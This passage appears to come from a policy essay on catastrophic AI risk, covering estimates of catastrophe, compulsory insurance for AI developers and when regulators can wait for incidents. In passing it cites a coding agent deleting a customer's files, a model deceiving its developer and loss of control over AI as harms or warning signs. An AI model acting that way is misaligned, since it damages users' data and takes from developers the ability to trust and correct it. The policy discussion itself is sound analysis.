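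These estimates can be at least partly tested soon, unlike a forecast for 2100. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would imply an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Five years without any catastrophe would still be noticeable evidence that the estimates were too high, unless the risks overlap almost completely.

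### Requiring insurance

Unlike survey participants, insurers lose money if they are wrong. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

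*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that compulsory insurance could help correct this. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for riskier practices and refuse to cover the worst. But an insured company may take less care, so the requirement reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiaries.

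The insurer would still have to set a price, and the banks' experience under Basel II shows how far apart two competent estimates can be. As with cyber insurance, a policy limit would make pricing easier, but victims would bear any losses that the insurer and the developer could not pay.

### Which harms can wait

Waiting is reasonable when the first clear incident is likely to be small and will teach us something about later ones. If a chatbot invents a refund policy or a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the damage is limited and investigators can usually find the cause. Regulators can let such cases accumulate, see which ones companies fix on their own, and write rules for the rest.

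A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use is a harder case. The first big failure could cost billions of dollars, though people would probably recover and learn from it. Without waiting for that failure, regulators can find out which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same provider, and whether their backups work.

For an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, the first clear evidence of harm could be the catastrophe itself. A rule that takes effect only after deaths would then come too late to prevent it, and a few years without incidents are a poor reason to relax. The rule has to respond to earlier signs, such as a model giving a novice working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, or deceiving its developer in ordinary use. How much evidence to require should still depend on how much the rule would burden people. A duty to report such events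 is easy to justify on thin evidence, but a ban on releasing open models needs a much stronger case, because most of the people who would lose access would have done no harm.
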